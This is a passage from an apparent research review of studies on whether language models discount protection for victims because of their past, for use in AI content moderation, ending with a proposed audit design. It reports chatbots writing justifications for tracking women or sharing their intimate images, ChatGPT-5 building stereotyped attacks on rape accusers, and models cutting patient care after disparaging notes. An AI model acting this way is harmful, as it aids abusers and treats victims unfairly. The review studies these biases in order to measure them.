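In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested whether models judge a victim less favourably if she had at first agreed to sex. In all three versions of the story, Alicia meets Michael at a party. In the baseline, they talk briefly and the party ends normally. In the second, Michael assaults her. In the third, Alicia agrees to sexual intimacy and then wants to stop, but Michael forces her to continue.

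Five models rated Alicia's trustworthiness and moral character on scales that went up to 9, and Liu combined the two ratings into one score. "No score" means the model never gave a valid rating.

| Model | No assault | Assault, no earlier consent | Assault after earlier consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.0 | No score | 9.0 |
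| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.7 | No score | No score |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9 | No score | 9.0 |

Liu concludes that the models did not penalise Alicia for her earlier consent. In the research by Jordan and Kouchaki that Liu uses for comparison, people scored a victim who had first consented about 0.9 points lower than one who had not. If the conclusion holds, these models are fairer than people in this respect.

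Only the two ChatGPT models scored both assaults, and all four scores were 9.0, the highest possible, so the scale could have hidden a difference between the two assaults. For example, without that limit, a model might have given Alicia 10.5 if she had never consented and 9.6 if she had. That gap would be as large as the human one, but both scores would be recorded as 9.0. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave her 9.0 even when nothing had happened to her, so its scores could not have risen in response to the assault.

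In another of Liu's experiments, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it intact or breaks it. When the iPad came back intact, the five models scored the student between 6.1 and 8.2, which left room for higher scores. All five scored her higher when the classmate broke it, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.5 in people. The models therefore showed the virtuous victim effect at least as strongly as people do, and some showed it much more strongly. This effect would raise the scores for both versions of an assaulted Alicia towards the top of the scale, where a penalty for earlier consent is hardest to detect.

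Four models gave the maximum score to a woman who had consented and then changed her mind, so any penalty was too small to bring her below it. A model with a strong prejudice against such women would probably have scored her lower.

Liu aimed for ten valid ratings for each model and version, and allowed up to 30 attempts to get them. Ten identical answers to one story show that a model answers that story consistently, but another story might produce a different result, so the repeated runs add less certainty than they seem to. The paper also contains an error. It reports that Gemini's score for Alicia rose by 1.1 points when she was assaulted after consenting, but the scores it gives, 6.9 and 9.0, differ by 2.1.

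The missing scores are a more serious problem. Liu discarded refusals and other unusable answers, and DeepSeek and Gemini gave no valid rating when Alicia had never consented, although both rated her when she had. Liu suggests that models may see the assault without earlier consent as more harmful. If so, that undermines the conclusion about fairness, because the refusals would reveal a penalty for earlier consent that the ratings did not show. The refusals could also have another cause, such as a safety filter that reacted to particular words in one version. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

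Even a reliable rating of Alicia's character would be weak evidence of whether a model would protect her. In Liu's story, it is a given fact that Michael assaulted her, so the models did not have to decide whether she had consented. A moderator who receives a report about an intimate video usually has to decide whether there was consent. An LLM judge could rate a woman as perfectly moral and still infer from her agreement to the filming that she probably agreed to the posting. In Pacilli and colleagues' experiment, too, opinions of Paola's morals barely affected people's willingness to help her.

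### When a refusal protects the victim

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chatbots to write short messages in which someone justifies the digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her or sharing her intimate images. The main result was refusals. Each chatbot received 1,600 requests, which varied the type of abuse, the woman's relationship to the abuser, how strongly she had resisted and whether she had ever consented.

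Refusal rates depended far more on the chatbot than on any of these details. Chatbots from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Google refused fewer than 1% of the requests, so details about the woman could hardly have lowered their refusal rates further. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 97%. The table shows how often these two complied, by the woman's history of consent.

| The woman's consent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied | ChatGPT 5.2 complied |
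|---|---|---|
| She never consented | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| She consented earlier, in a different context | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| She explicitly withdrew her consent | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Her earlier consent was unclear | 5.2% | 4.0% |

If the chatbots discounted harm to women who had once consented, we would expect them to comply more often in the second row than in the first. ChatGPT complied at about the same rate, and Claude complied less often. This is the best evidence in these studies that earlier consent does not always reduce protection, because it shows whether the model protected the victim rather than how it judged her.

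But the requests differed in more than earlier consent, because the description of a woman who had consented before also mentioned that she now considered the situation different. That sentence may have drawn Claude's attention to her objection and made it more likely to refuse. The percentages are also based on few cases of compliance, 23 of 400 requests in the first row and seven of 400 in the second.

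The woman's relationship to the abuser had a much clearer effect. Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of requests that were identical except that one described the victim as a partner, such as a wife or fiancée, and the other as a stranger or acquaintance. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers had chosen more pairs from situations where the chatbots had already complied, so these ratios do not describe ordinary use. In the balanced set of requests, Claude complied with 30 of 320 about a wife or live-in partner and with one of 320 about a stranger.

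Lyu and colleagues connect this to a long legal tradition of treating violence between partners as a private matter. Being married is not past conduct that seems to invite harm, so the result isn't quite a discount in the sense used here. Still, it shows that a fact about the victim can reduce her protection even when the requested abuse is the same. Many people who share intimate images are partners or former partners, and an LLM judge that treated such cases as private quarrels would fail their victims. In these tests, however, the two stricter chatbots rarely helped justify image-based sexual abuse. Claude did so for six of 400 requests and ChatGPT for ten, compared with 37 and 48 for tracking.

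In 43 of the 54 cases where Claude failed by complying, it first criticised the behaviour or noted that it might be illegal, then wrote the justification anyway. A researcher who recorded only the opinions in these answers might have counted them as support for the victim.

### Models as jurors and defence lawyers

A simulated sexual assault trial is closer to moderation than a story that states who did what, because the model has to judge disputed accounts. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-juror experiment using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as the jurors. The models read an eight-page trial transcript, estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty and gave a verdict. The researchers collected 2,304 responses across 24 versions of the transcript.

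The versions varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of people accusing him (one or five), and how long the complainant had waited to report (5, 20 or 35 years). Only the delay concerns her behaviour, and it came after the alleged assault. Her sexual history did not vary, so the experiment can't show whether it would have affected the verdict.

The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.6 times as high after five years as after 35. In the original experiment, the delay made little difference to people. The models also rated the complainant's memory as weaker after longer delays, which partly explains their lower estimates of guilt. Memory fades, so a delay can be legitimate evidence. But people who believe rape myths often expect a genuine victim to report at once, and a model that had learned this expectation would also give lower estimates after a delay. The experiment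 doesn't show how much fading memory and this expectation each contributed.

The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Several independent accusations can be good evidence, but many courts restrict evidence of a defendant's other alleged offences because jurors may give it too much weight. The models used allegations about the defendant's conduct on other occasions. They might also use a complainant's history if a transcript included it, but that remains untested.

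The models gave higher estimates of guilt than the human jurors (an average of about 64 out of 100, against 59) but convicted less often (in 21% of cases, against 49%). Some models' explanations cited the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A moderation model could likewise rate an insult as harmful but leave it up because the rule seems to require more proof.

The format of the question could reverse a result. With one transcript at a time, the models gave slightly higher estimates of guilt for the dentist than for the landscaper. With the two transcripts side by side, o1 judged the landscaper more likely to be guilty. Sun and colleagues also found that Claude mostly refused to choose between the defendants in side-by-side comparisons. A direct question about which person deserves more protection might therefore be poor evidence of how a model treats each of them in a separate case.

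Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026), in *The biased co-counsel*, told ChatGPT-5 to act as an aggressive defence lawyer in Greece for a client accused of rape. The accuser and the client already knew each other, both had drunk alcohol at a social gathering, and the accuser reported the incident 48 hours later. The prompt asked for ten reasons why the allegation might be false, along with further facts that could influence a judge. The researchers varied whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman, and ran each version 30 times.

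The prompt included no sexual history, and the earlier acquaintance was the same in every version. The versions differed only in the accuser's identity, but the defence changed with it. The table shows how many of the 30 answers for each accuser contained each idea.

| Idea in the defence | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner or family member put pressure on the accuser | 28 | 18 | 12 |
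| The accuser wanted to damage someone's career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| The accuser wanted validation of an identity or a way to cope | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| The accuser behaved normally afterwards | 29 | 12 | 14 |
| Activists or other people advised the accuser | 8 | 4 | 24 |

ChatGPT also brought up the accuser's past when the prompt gave no information about it. When asked which unknown facts could help establish what had happened, it mentioned medical or psychological history in 80% of its answers about the transgender woman, but rarely in its answers about the other two accusers. Nothing in the facts made this history more relevant to her case, so the most likely explanation is a stereotype about transgender people.

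The prompt cast ChatGPT as a defence lawyer and explicitly asked for reasons to doubt the accusation, so the study does not show that it would blame these accusers if it were acting as a judge. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos acknowledge this and base their argument on how its answers differed between accusers, which the shared instructions can't explain. The counts also depend on how the two researchers grouped differently worded answers, though they agreed on most of the main categories.

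These defences could still matter for moderation. If a platform removes a man's post, he could ask a chatbot to write his appeal, and the chatbot might fill it with plausible attacks on the woman's motives. An LLM judge would then read those attacks as part of the case. No study described here tested whether such an appeal would succeed, but the experiment shows how easily a chatbot can write one.

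### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Peleg-Koriat and colleagues gave four models the same vignettes, so a difference in the stories can't explain why Grok agreed with rape myths more than Gemini did. It also can't explain why the six chatbots tested by Lyu and colleagues refused at different rates. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones, so the rankings may no longer hold.

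The finding that some models reproduce rape myths and Liu's finding of no penalty for earlier consent could both be right about the models that answered. The two studies have only one model in common, Claude Sonnet 4, and it gave no valid rating for either assault in Liu's study. The studies also measured different things. Liu's models rated a woman's moral character, whereas rape myths can excuse the offender or shift responsibility to the victim without calling her immoral.

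Nearly identical models can give different answers when the task changes. Two versions of ChatGPT 5 gave Alicia full marks for moral character in a task that invites sympathy. But ChatGPT-5 readily supplied reasons to disbelieve an accuser when its role was to defend the accused, which requires suspicion. An LLM judge must apply a rule to a disputed case, and neither result is a good guide to how it would do that.

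The ceiling in Liu's ratings may account for part of the apparent difference between models and people. A general sympathy towards women would make such ceilings more common. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that when users had fallen out with someone in an everyday conflict, models judged that person less responsible if she was a woman. Such sympathy could raise the ratings of two women with different pasts to the same ceiling, hiding a difference in how models judge them.

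Refusals skew Claude's results more than any other model's, so we can learn least from these experiments about how Claude would treat a victim's past. But when someone asked for help justifying abuse, the same reluctance to answer led Claude to protect the victim better than any other chatbot did.

When an LLM judge refuses to assess a report because the image is too explicit, the effect on the victim depends on what the platform does next. If the platform sends the case to a person, the victim may face only a delay. If it treats the refusal as a finding that no rule was broken, the image stays up, as happened when Meta automatically closed the report about the Indian public figure. A platform that does this could give the least protection to people in the most explicit images, even if its model never blamed a victim.

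## Whether models let a person's past change how they treat them

A language model may judge that someone is partly to blame for their own misfortune and still treat them like anyone else. For example, an LLM judge could conclude that the woman in the holiday photo invited the insult and still remove it. Researchers have tested whether blaming someone changes how models treat them, but in medicine and everyday disputes rather than in moderation. Two medical experiments had conflicting results. In one, most models did not penalize patients for bad habits. In the other, a single disparaging sentence about a patient changed the care that models recommended.

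### Two patients and one kidney

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models a dilemma that other researchers had already put to people. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. They tested seven of the models both with and without a *reasoning* mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations.

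In one part of the experiment, the models read that Patient A had received the kidney because of Patient B's habit. They then rated how responsible B was for three things, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Patient B is responsible for | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

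Across all 19 configurations, the average rating for the habit was 4.43, almost identical to people's 4.42.

In another part, the models had to choose between giving the kidney to Patient A, giving it to Patient B and picking one of them at random. This time Patient B had given up the habit, and a doctor expected both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The only remaining reason to prefer A was the belief that B deserved the kidney less for having helped cause the illness.

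People chose Patient A in 67.6% of their decisions, compared with 9.4% for reasoning models and 24.7% for non-reasoning models. Both kinds of model usually left the choice to chance. The models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide based on B's habit, with average ratings of 5.6 and 3.9 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7.

The models agreed with people less in this part than the table suggests. When asked whether it would be B's own fault to miss out on the kidney, the models averaged 2.9 out of 7, while people averaged 4.8. One reason is that some versions said B could not have known the habit was dangerous. The models treated this as a strong excuse, but people gave it little weight. The best evidence that models separate blame from treatment comes from the versions in which B knew the risk. In those versions, the models rated B's responsibility for the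 kidney failure at 5.1, close to people's overall average of 5.2, but chose Patient A only 24.2% of the time.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model, was harsher than people, almost always choosing Patient A and never choosing at random. It was one of 11 non-reasoning configurations, so it alone accounts for about nine of the 24.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people's choices, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8% of decisions without reasoning and 1.7% with it. A platform could therefore change how much a person's past matters by switching models or by turning reasoning on or off.

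To find out why models chose at random, Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning that five configurations wrote out across 450 decisions. In 279 of these, the model had rated B highly responsible but still left the choice to chance. In 97% of those, the text acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness as a reason to set it aside. The two most capable models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, chose at random in 98% of their decisions, and the three lightweight ones in 72%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models refuse on principle to choose based on responsibility. That may be right, but they sorted the texts with a keyword search, and OpenAI's models supplied explanations rather than their internal reasoning.

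The preference for chance was weaker when the models got each question on its own. The share of random choices was then 64%, compared with 83% in the main test, where each model worked through many similar cases in one conversation. An LLM judge usually judges each case separately, so the lower figure is more relevant to moderation.

This is still the clearest sign that a model can blame someone without treating them worse. The Israeli police officers responded similarly when they blamed a woman more for photographing herself but were no more lenient towards the man who distributed the pictures. In some respects, fair treatment should be easier in moderation. Removing an insult takes nothing from another victim, whereas giving the kidney to B means denying it to A. B's habit may also have caused the illness, but selling adult content does not cause a stranger to write an insult.

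In other respects, moderation is harder. The kidney question compares two nearly identical patients, so the habit is clearly the only reason to treat them differently. An LLM judge is given a report about one woman, with her past among many other details and nobody to compare her with. It also can't toss a coin, because it must either leave the comment up or remove it.

Two smaller findings suggest which targets AI moderators might treat worse. The models' average fault rating was 3.8 when B knew the risk and 1.5 when B could not have known. An LLM judge that reasoned the same way could blame a woman who sells videos if they are leaked, on the grounds that everyone in her trade knows subscribers leak. Models and people also held B less responsible for missing out on the kidney if B had given up the habit, by 0.9 and 0.8 points out of 5 respectively. A woman who has left sex work might therefore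 get more sympathy than one who still does it, although the rule on insults is the same for both.

A model that ignores a person's past when judging what they deserve may still use it to make predictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always chose at random when the patients needed a kidney or lung cancer treatment. When they needed a hip replacement, where smoking raises the risk of infection, it chose the non-smoker 85% of the time. Few other models changed in this way, and the average difference between the three treatments could be due to chance. But a moderation model could similarly predict that a woman who sells nude pictures probably consented to the one it is reviewing.

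### Notes that disparage the patient

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, varied how a doctor's notes described the same patient. Medical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain), obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then wrote versions with up to 21 disparaging phrases expressing doubt ("claims", "insists"), blame ("failed to", "noncompliant") or contempt ("narcotic dependent"). Nine models each chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 (least care) to 100 (most care).

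All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when given the disparaging notes. A single disparaging sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and the shift grew as the researchers added more. The wording affected the recommendations far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. Qwen and DeepSeek models changed their recommendations most, and GLM, another Chinese model, changed them least.

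Doubt reduced the recommended care more than blame or contempt did. This matters for reports of intimate images, where the decision may depend on whether the moderator believes a woman who says she did not consent. A report that says she "claims" the video was stolen could harm her case more than one that calls her irresponsible.

The models also rated their attitude to the patient, including their respect for him and how likely he was to exaggerate. These scores fell in every model and for every condition, but some models' treatment recommendations stayed fairly stable. For sickle cell disease, attitude scores fell the most and treatment scores fell the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that standard guidelines for treating sickle cell pain may have limited the drop in treatment scores, but no version of the experiment removed the guidelines to test this. If they are right, a specific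 moderation rule might protect a disreputable target in the same way.

The researchers tried two remedies on the model that had done worst for each condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect without eliminating it. This benefit shrank when the notes contained many disparaging phrases, and it almost disappeared in the cirrhosis case, which used a Gemini model. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment helped less than longer reasoning did. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

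The two versions of each note would lead a careful reader to believe different things about the patient, although Huang and colleagues attribute the whole effect to wording because vital signs and laboratory results were the same in both. In the neutral note, the man with cirrhosis "has remained abstinent from alcohol" for 18 months, while in the other he "claims to have remained abstinent". A doctor deciding whether to refer him for a liver transplant has a legitimate reason to care about that difference. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient had trouble getting to an appointment after moving home, whereas in the disparaging one he "no-showed" and also swore at a nurse.

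Some of the change in treatment may therefore be a response to evidence rather than tone. This could also help explain why rewriting worked poorly. The instructions forbade the model to add information, so it could remove "no-showed" but not restore a reason the note had left out. Still, evidence can't explain all of the change, since swearing at a nurse, for instance, doesn't make a man's pain less severe.

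This task resembles moderation more than the kidney dilemma does. The model receives one person's case in someone else's words and decides what to do for them. Moderation cases can also contain loaded descriptions, whether from the thread, an appeal by the person who posted the content, or another model's summary. The woman's report might reach the judge as "She says a subscriber reposted her video without permission" or as "She sells porn and now claims a customer 'stole' it". The results suggest that these summaries could lead to different verdicts, but the size of the difference is hard to predict because a treatment plan involves more discretion than a rule about reposted videos. The researchers also switched off reasoning or kept it to a minimum in the main test. A platform might do the same to save money, but could expect a smaller effect if it allowed more reasoning.

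### Open reasons and loaded wording

The two experiments may differ because models disregard a person's past when someone openly gives it as a reason to treat that person worse, but are influenced by it when it only affects how the person is described. Developers train models to avoid open discrimination, and denying someone a kidney because they smoked looks like discrimination. Verbs such as "claims" and "insists" don't look like discrimination, so they may affect the answer without bringing fairness into the model's reasoning.

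Neither experiment tested this hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in many other ways that could explain the results. Only one offered a random choice. One removed any medical reason to count the habit against the patient, while the other introduced new reasons for doubt.

A direct test would give an LLM judge the same insult with different information about its target. One version would include nothing about her, another would include "She sells adult videos by subscription", and a third would include "She peddles porn to anyone who'll pay". If the hypothesis is right, the judge will remove the insult equally often in the first two versions and less often in the third. The hypothesis would be wrong if the neutral sentence about her work reduced removals as much as the hostile one, or if the hostile one made no difference. The test would also need a hostile description of a woman with a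 respectable past, such as "She claims to be a nurse and never stops complaining". If that reduced removals just as much, the cause would be hostility in general and not her past.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers had four models judge 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. The models judged each post in its original form and in several altered versions. Some versions added a sentence about past behaviour, such as the narrator admitting to having reacted this way before, or saying that the other person had "done this kind of thing before".

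Those sentences belonged to a group of six additions, which also included claims that friends agreed or disagreed with the narrator. The additions changed 10.8% of verdicts on average, while trivial edits changed 7.5%. When the models judged the same post again, they gave a different verdict about 8.3% of the time. Retelling the same events in a different voice, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

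How the story was told mattered more than an openly stated past, which would support the hypothesis if the comparison were fair. But a retelling rewrites the whole post, while the additions were one sentence long. The sentences about past behaviour also tended to move blame in the expected direction, so the models did not ignore an openly stated past. This counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Taking the past into account may have been reasonable, because someone who has behaved badly before is more likely to have done so this time. A woman's earlier work, however, gives a moderator much less evidence about whether a stranger's comment is abusive.

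When the narrator defended themselves with a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts against them rose by 1.9 percentage points. A woman who reports an insult might get a similar reaction if she adds that there is nothing wrong with selling videos. But a moderator's task is to judge the comment she reported, which it can do without assessing her defence.

### When the person harmed is a woman

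A model's view of the person harmed can also affect its verdict on someone else. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* tested this with 11,270 posts from the same forum. The researchers rewrote each post in four versions, changing the gender of the writer, the other person, or both. The models judged whether the writer was at fault. This has the same structure as moderation, where the model judges the stranger's comment and the woman is only the person the comment affects.

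All four models were more likely to blame the writer if the other person was a woman. The table shows how much this multiplied the odds of blame, and how often a verdict changed when the researchers switched either person's gender.

| Model | Odds of blaming the writer if the other person is a woman | Verdicts that changed with either person's gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 times as high | 10.7% |
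| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.1 times as high | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 3.5 times as high | 6.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 2.7 times as high | 19.1% |

Large increases in the odds changed few verdicts, because most posts were far from borderline. If a model had a 1% chance of blaming the writer when the other person was a man, multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise that chance to about 8.5%, and the model would still usually excuse the writer. Qwen had the smallest multiplier but changed its verdicts most often. After subtracting the changes that went against women, between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons shifted in women's favour, depending on the model.

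The writer's own gender mattered less than that of the person affected. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds of blame by between 9% and 52%, while making the affected person a woman increased them.

Part of the effect may come from romantic relationships, because changing one person's gender also turns a straight couple into a gay one or the reverse. But in the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, the odds of blame were still about 2 to 4 times as high when the other person was a woman. The models also rated her as more harmed, more sympathetic and more in need of protection than a man in the same position, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. Verdicts were more likely to turn against the writer when harm and sympathy ratings rose, but this doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change.

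The experiment shows that a model can judge the same behaviour differently depending on who suffers from it, although it tested gender rather than past conduct, and no platform rule applied to the disputes. Both this experiment and the high moral ratings that Liu's models gave to victims show that the bias can lead to extra protection. In moderation, such a bias would probably disadvantage men, whose reports might need to describe more serious abuse to get the same result.

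The bias may not favour all women equally. The paper cites earlier psychological research in which people rewarded women for fitting traditional roles and penalised them for departing from those roles. If models have learned the same pattern, they could protect a sex worker less than a nurse, even if they still protected both more than a man. The researchers varied only gender, so their results don't show whether this happens.

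### Drivers who took risks

For the master's thesis *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*, Oguz (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each read 144 short reports about a driver who had crashed into a tree and died or suffered a spinal injury. The driver had taken a risk by checking a phone, speeding or driving after 16 hours awake. The reports also varied the driver's age and gender, the city, and whether the trip was private or for a food delivery job.

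When asked who was primarily responsible, the models named the driver in every private case. If the driver was delivering food, they named the company 69.4% of the time. Age and gender made no difference. When the models were asked how to prevent such accidents, 89.5% of their suggestions concerned companies, roads, technology or regulation rather than the driver alone.

Oguz concludes that the models have no fixed view of responsibility and adapt to what they think the user wants. But a model could give the same answers without adapting to the user, because an employer that sets delivery schedules may share responsibility for a tired or speeding driver, and prevention is a different question from blame.

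The thesis also can't show whether risky behaviour increases blame, because every driver had taken a risk, and it had no careful driver who crashed for some other reason to compare them with. No one else had attacked or hit the drivers either, so in the private cases the models had no obvious other person to blame. In moderation, they can always blame the stranger who wrote the comment.

The traffic results suggest that it could matter a great deal whether a platform asks an LLM judge who is responsible for the abuse or whether the comment breaks a rule, but they don't show how that choice would affect people with a disreputable past.

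### Details that should not matter

Adding information about a target also makes the prompt longer, and models can react to details that have nothing to do with the case. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories or pictures before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and none of them changed the facts of the question.

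The effects could be large. An unpleasant story made Gemma, a small Google model, 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong. A small Llama model became 30 points less likely to choose the right action in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Neutral stories also produced most of that drop, and unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most nine points more. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests, changed less. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and they made two of the small models more sensitive to it.

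Even the direction of such an effect on moderation is uncertain. Unpleasant stories made the models harsher about other people's actions, so an unpleasant profile or thread could make an LLM judge harsher towards the stranger's comment, which would give the woman more protection. But the stories were unrelated to anyone in the moral questions, whereas a news report about a fraud conviction is about the woman herself, so the judge might disapprove of her instead. The effects had no consistent direction in longer posts from the Reddit forum, which are more like real reports.

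The format of the task can matter more than the details of the case. In the experiment by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, about 23% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain a verdict before giving it instead of afterwards. A similar share changed when the researchers moved the same instructions to a different part of the prompt. When they removed the instructions and let the models answer freely, the share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A model that treats a sex worker fairly in casual conversation may therefore treat her differently when asked for a verdict.

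Verdicts were least stable when the models had originally found nobody at fault. Altering the post changed 54% of those verdicts, compared with 8.9% when the models had blamed the other person. If moderation follows the same pattern, irrelevant details will have little effect on how models judge a blatant insult such as "worthless whore" but could determine how they judge a sarcastic remark about a woman's videos.

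Relevant context also changes models' moral judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm. They added a clearer benefit, a vivid description of suffering or a personal tie, such as making the hostages members of the decision-maker's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The models that followed the rule most firmly without these additions shifted about as much as the rest.

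These dilemmas are only a loose guide to moderation, because leaving an insult online doesn't rescue anyone. But they show why testing an LLM judge on comments without context could miss a problem. The judge might always remove "You disgust me" when the comment appears alone, but leave it up when the thread explains that the woman being insulted once cheated the commenter's grandmother out of her savings.

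## How to measure the discount

No study described so far gave a moderation system the same rule-breaking comment with and without the target's sexual past or criminal record. The basic test is simple. A researcher gives the system each case twice, once with nothing known about the target and once with her past added, and records whether it protects her. The discount is the difference between the two rates across many cases:

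*Discount = protection rate with no known past − protection rate with past conduct added*

If a judge removes 87% of comments when it has no information about the targets and 81% when it has information about their past conduct, the discount is six percentage points. A negative discount would mean that the judge protected targets more when it had that information.

### Choosing the comments

The test needs content that the written rule forbids no matter who the target is, so that the rule can't explain a gap in removals. A researcher studying a particular platform can use the strictest tier of its rules, and one studying a model in general can write a simple rule such as "Remove any comment that degrades a person".

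The comments should include sarcastic and politely worded insults, because a judge would remove nearly all blatant ones whatever the woman's past. The same problem affected the study of everyday conflicts, *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, where the DeepSeek model excused the writer in 96% of cases and so could change few verdicts. People who know the rule should first confirm, without seeing anyone's past, that it forbids each comment.

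As in any swap audit, each comment also has to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Jin and colleagues, for example, left out templates containing slurs for a specific group. A general insult such as "People like you should be ashamed to exist" would work.

### Varying the past

The target's past conduct can vary in type, in how closely it relates to the harm, and in how the judge learns about it. The table lists possible facts about a woman who receives that insult under her holiday photo. None of these facts makes the comment acceptable under the rule.

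| Type of past | Unrelated to the photo | Related to the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | She sells adult videos. | The photo advertises the adult videos she sells. |
| Public | She acts in a television series. | The photo promotes the television series she acts in. |
| Controversial | She has a conviction for fraud. | She paid for the holiday with money from her fraud. |

A case can convey each fact to the judge model through a neutral statement, loaded wording ("She peddles porn") or a real name, which requires the model to recall the person's past from its training. Combining three types of past conduct, two degrees of relevance and three ways of conveying the conduct gives 18 versions of each case, plus one with no past conduct.

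Real names are the hardest to handle because each one brings in everything the model has learned about the person, including her looks, politics and nationality, and no invented name can match that. The researcher can use many names of each type, compare them with equally famous people who lack that past, and check separately that the model recognises them. Even then, the result will be less certain than one from a test that states the person's past conduct directly.

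Testing every combination of past and wording shows whether their effects add up or reinforce each other. Suppose a sexual past lowers the removal rate by four points when stated neutrally, and loaded wording lowers it by five points when it describes a respectable past. If a loaded description of a sexual past lowers the rate by nine points, the effects add up. If it lowers the rate by 15 points, the extra six are what statisticians call an *interaction*.

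Researchers can easily mistake the sum of separate effects for an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) examines audits that vary several attributes at once. Its test for interactions confirmed only 3% of the combinations that simpler comparisons had flagged. Real interactions are also easy to miss. In simulated data with a single planted interaction, the test found it 90% of the time when its size was 1 on the paper's scale, but only 6% of the time when its size was 0.5. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore establish whether a stated past matters before looking for interactions.

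### Controls

The tests with irrelevant stories showed that extra text can change a verdict by itself, which can make results misleading. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They then re-examined a published medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect when compared with the effect of a paraphrase.

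The test therefore needs a version with a neutral biography of the same length, such as "She teaches geography" in place of "She sells adult videos". The match in length matters. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model changed 14% of its answers to one of the medical questions, up from 6%. The neutral version of a long news story about a fraud trial should be an equally long story about something harmless, such as a school fair.

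Such a control can also strengthen a finding. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes testing five models by adding either a racial label or the irrelevant word "standing" to the same inputs. "Black" shifted the average score by 0.10, while "standing" shifted it by less than 0.01, so the addition of a word could not by itself explain the result.

A single sentence can't describe a person's past without conveying other information. The judge can infer something about the woman's income, and perhaps her age, from "She sells adult videos." Yang and colleagues point out that any edit introduces both the fact under study and the words that express it. Testing several wordings of each past, and several neutral jobs, would show whether the effect depends on one phrase.

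The test also needs cases where past conduct *should* change the verdict. A system that removed every comment and picture would have a discount of zero, but only because it ignored the facts. For an intimate picture, the researcher can add a signed release in which the woman allows the account that posted it to publish it. A judge applying only a rule on non-consensual images should then leave the picture up. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of check. After swapping a patient's gender, they asked two Llama models whether the patient was male, and the answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, which confirmed that their method could detect a real effect.

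A moderation test should drop a case if the past conduct added to it contradicts the rest of the report. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, similarly left 22 cases out of its comparisons because changing the patient's gender would have made them implausible, as with pregnancy.

### A worked example

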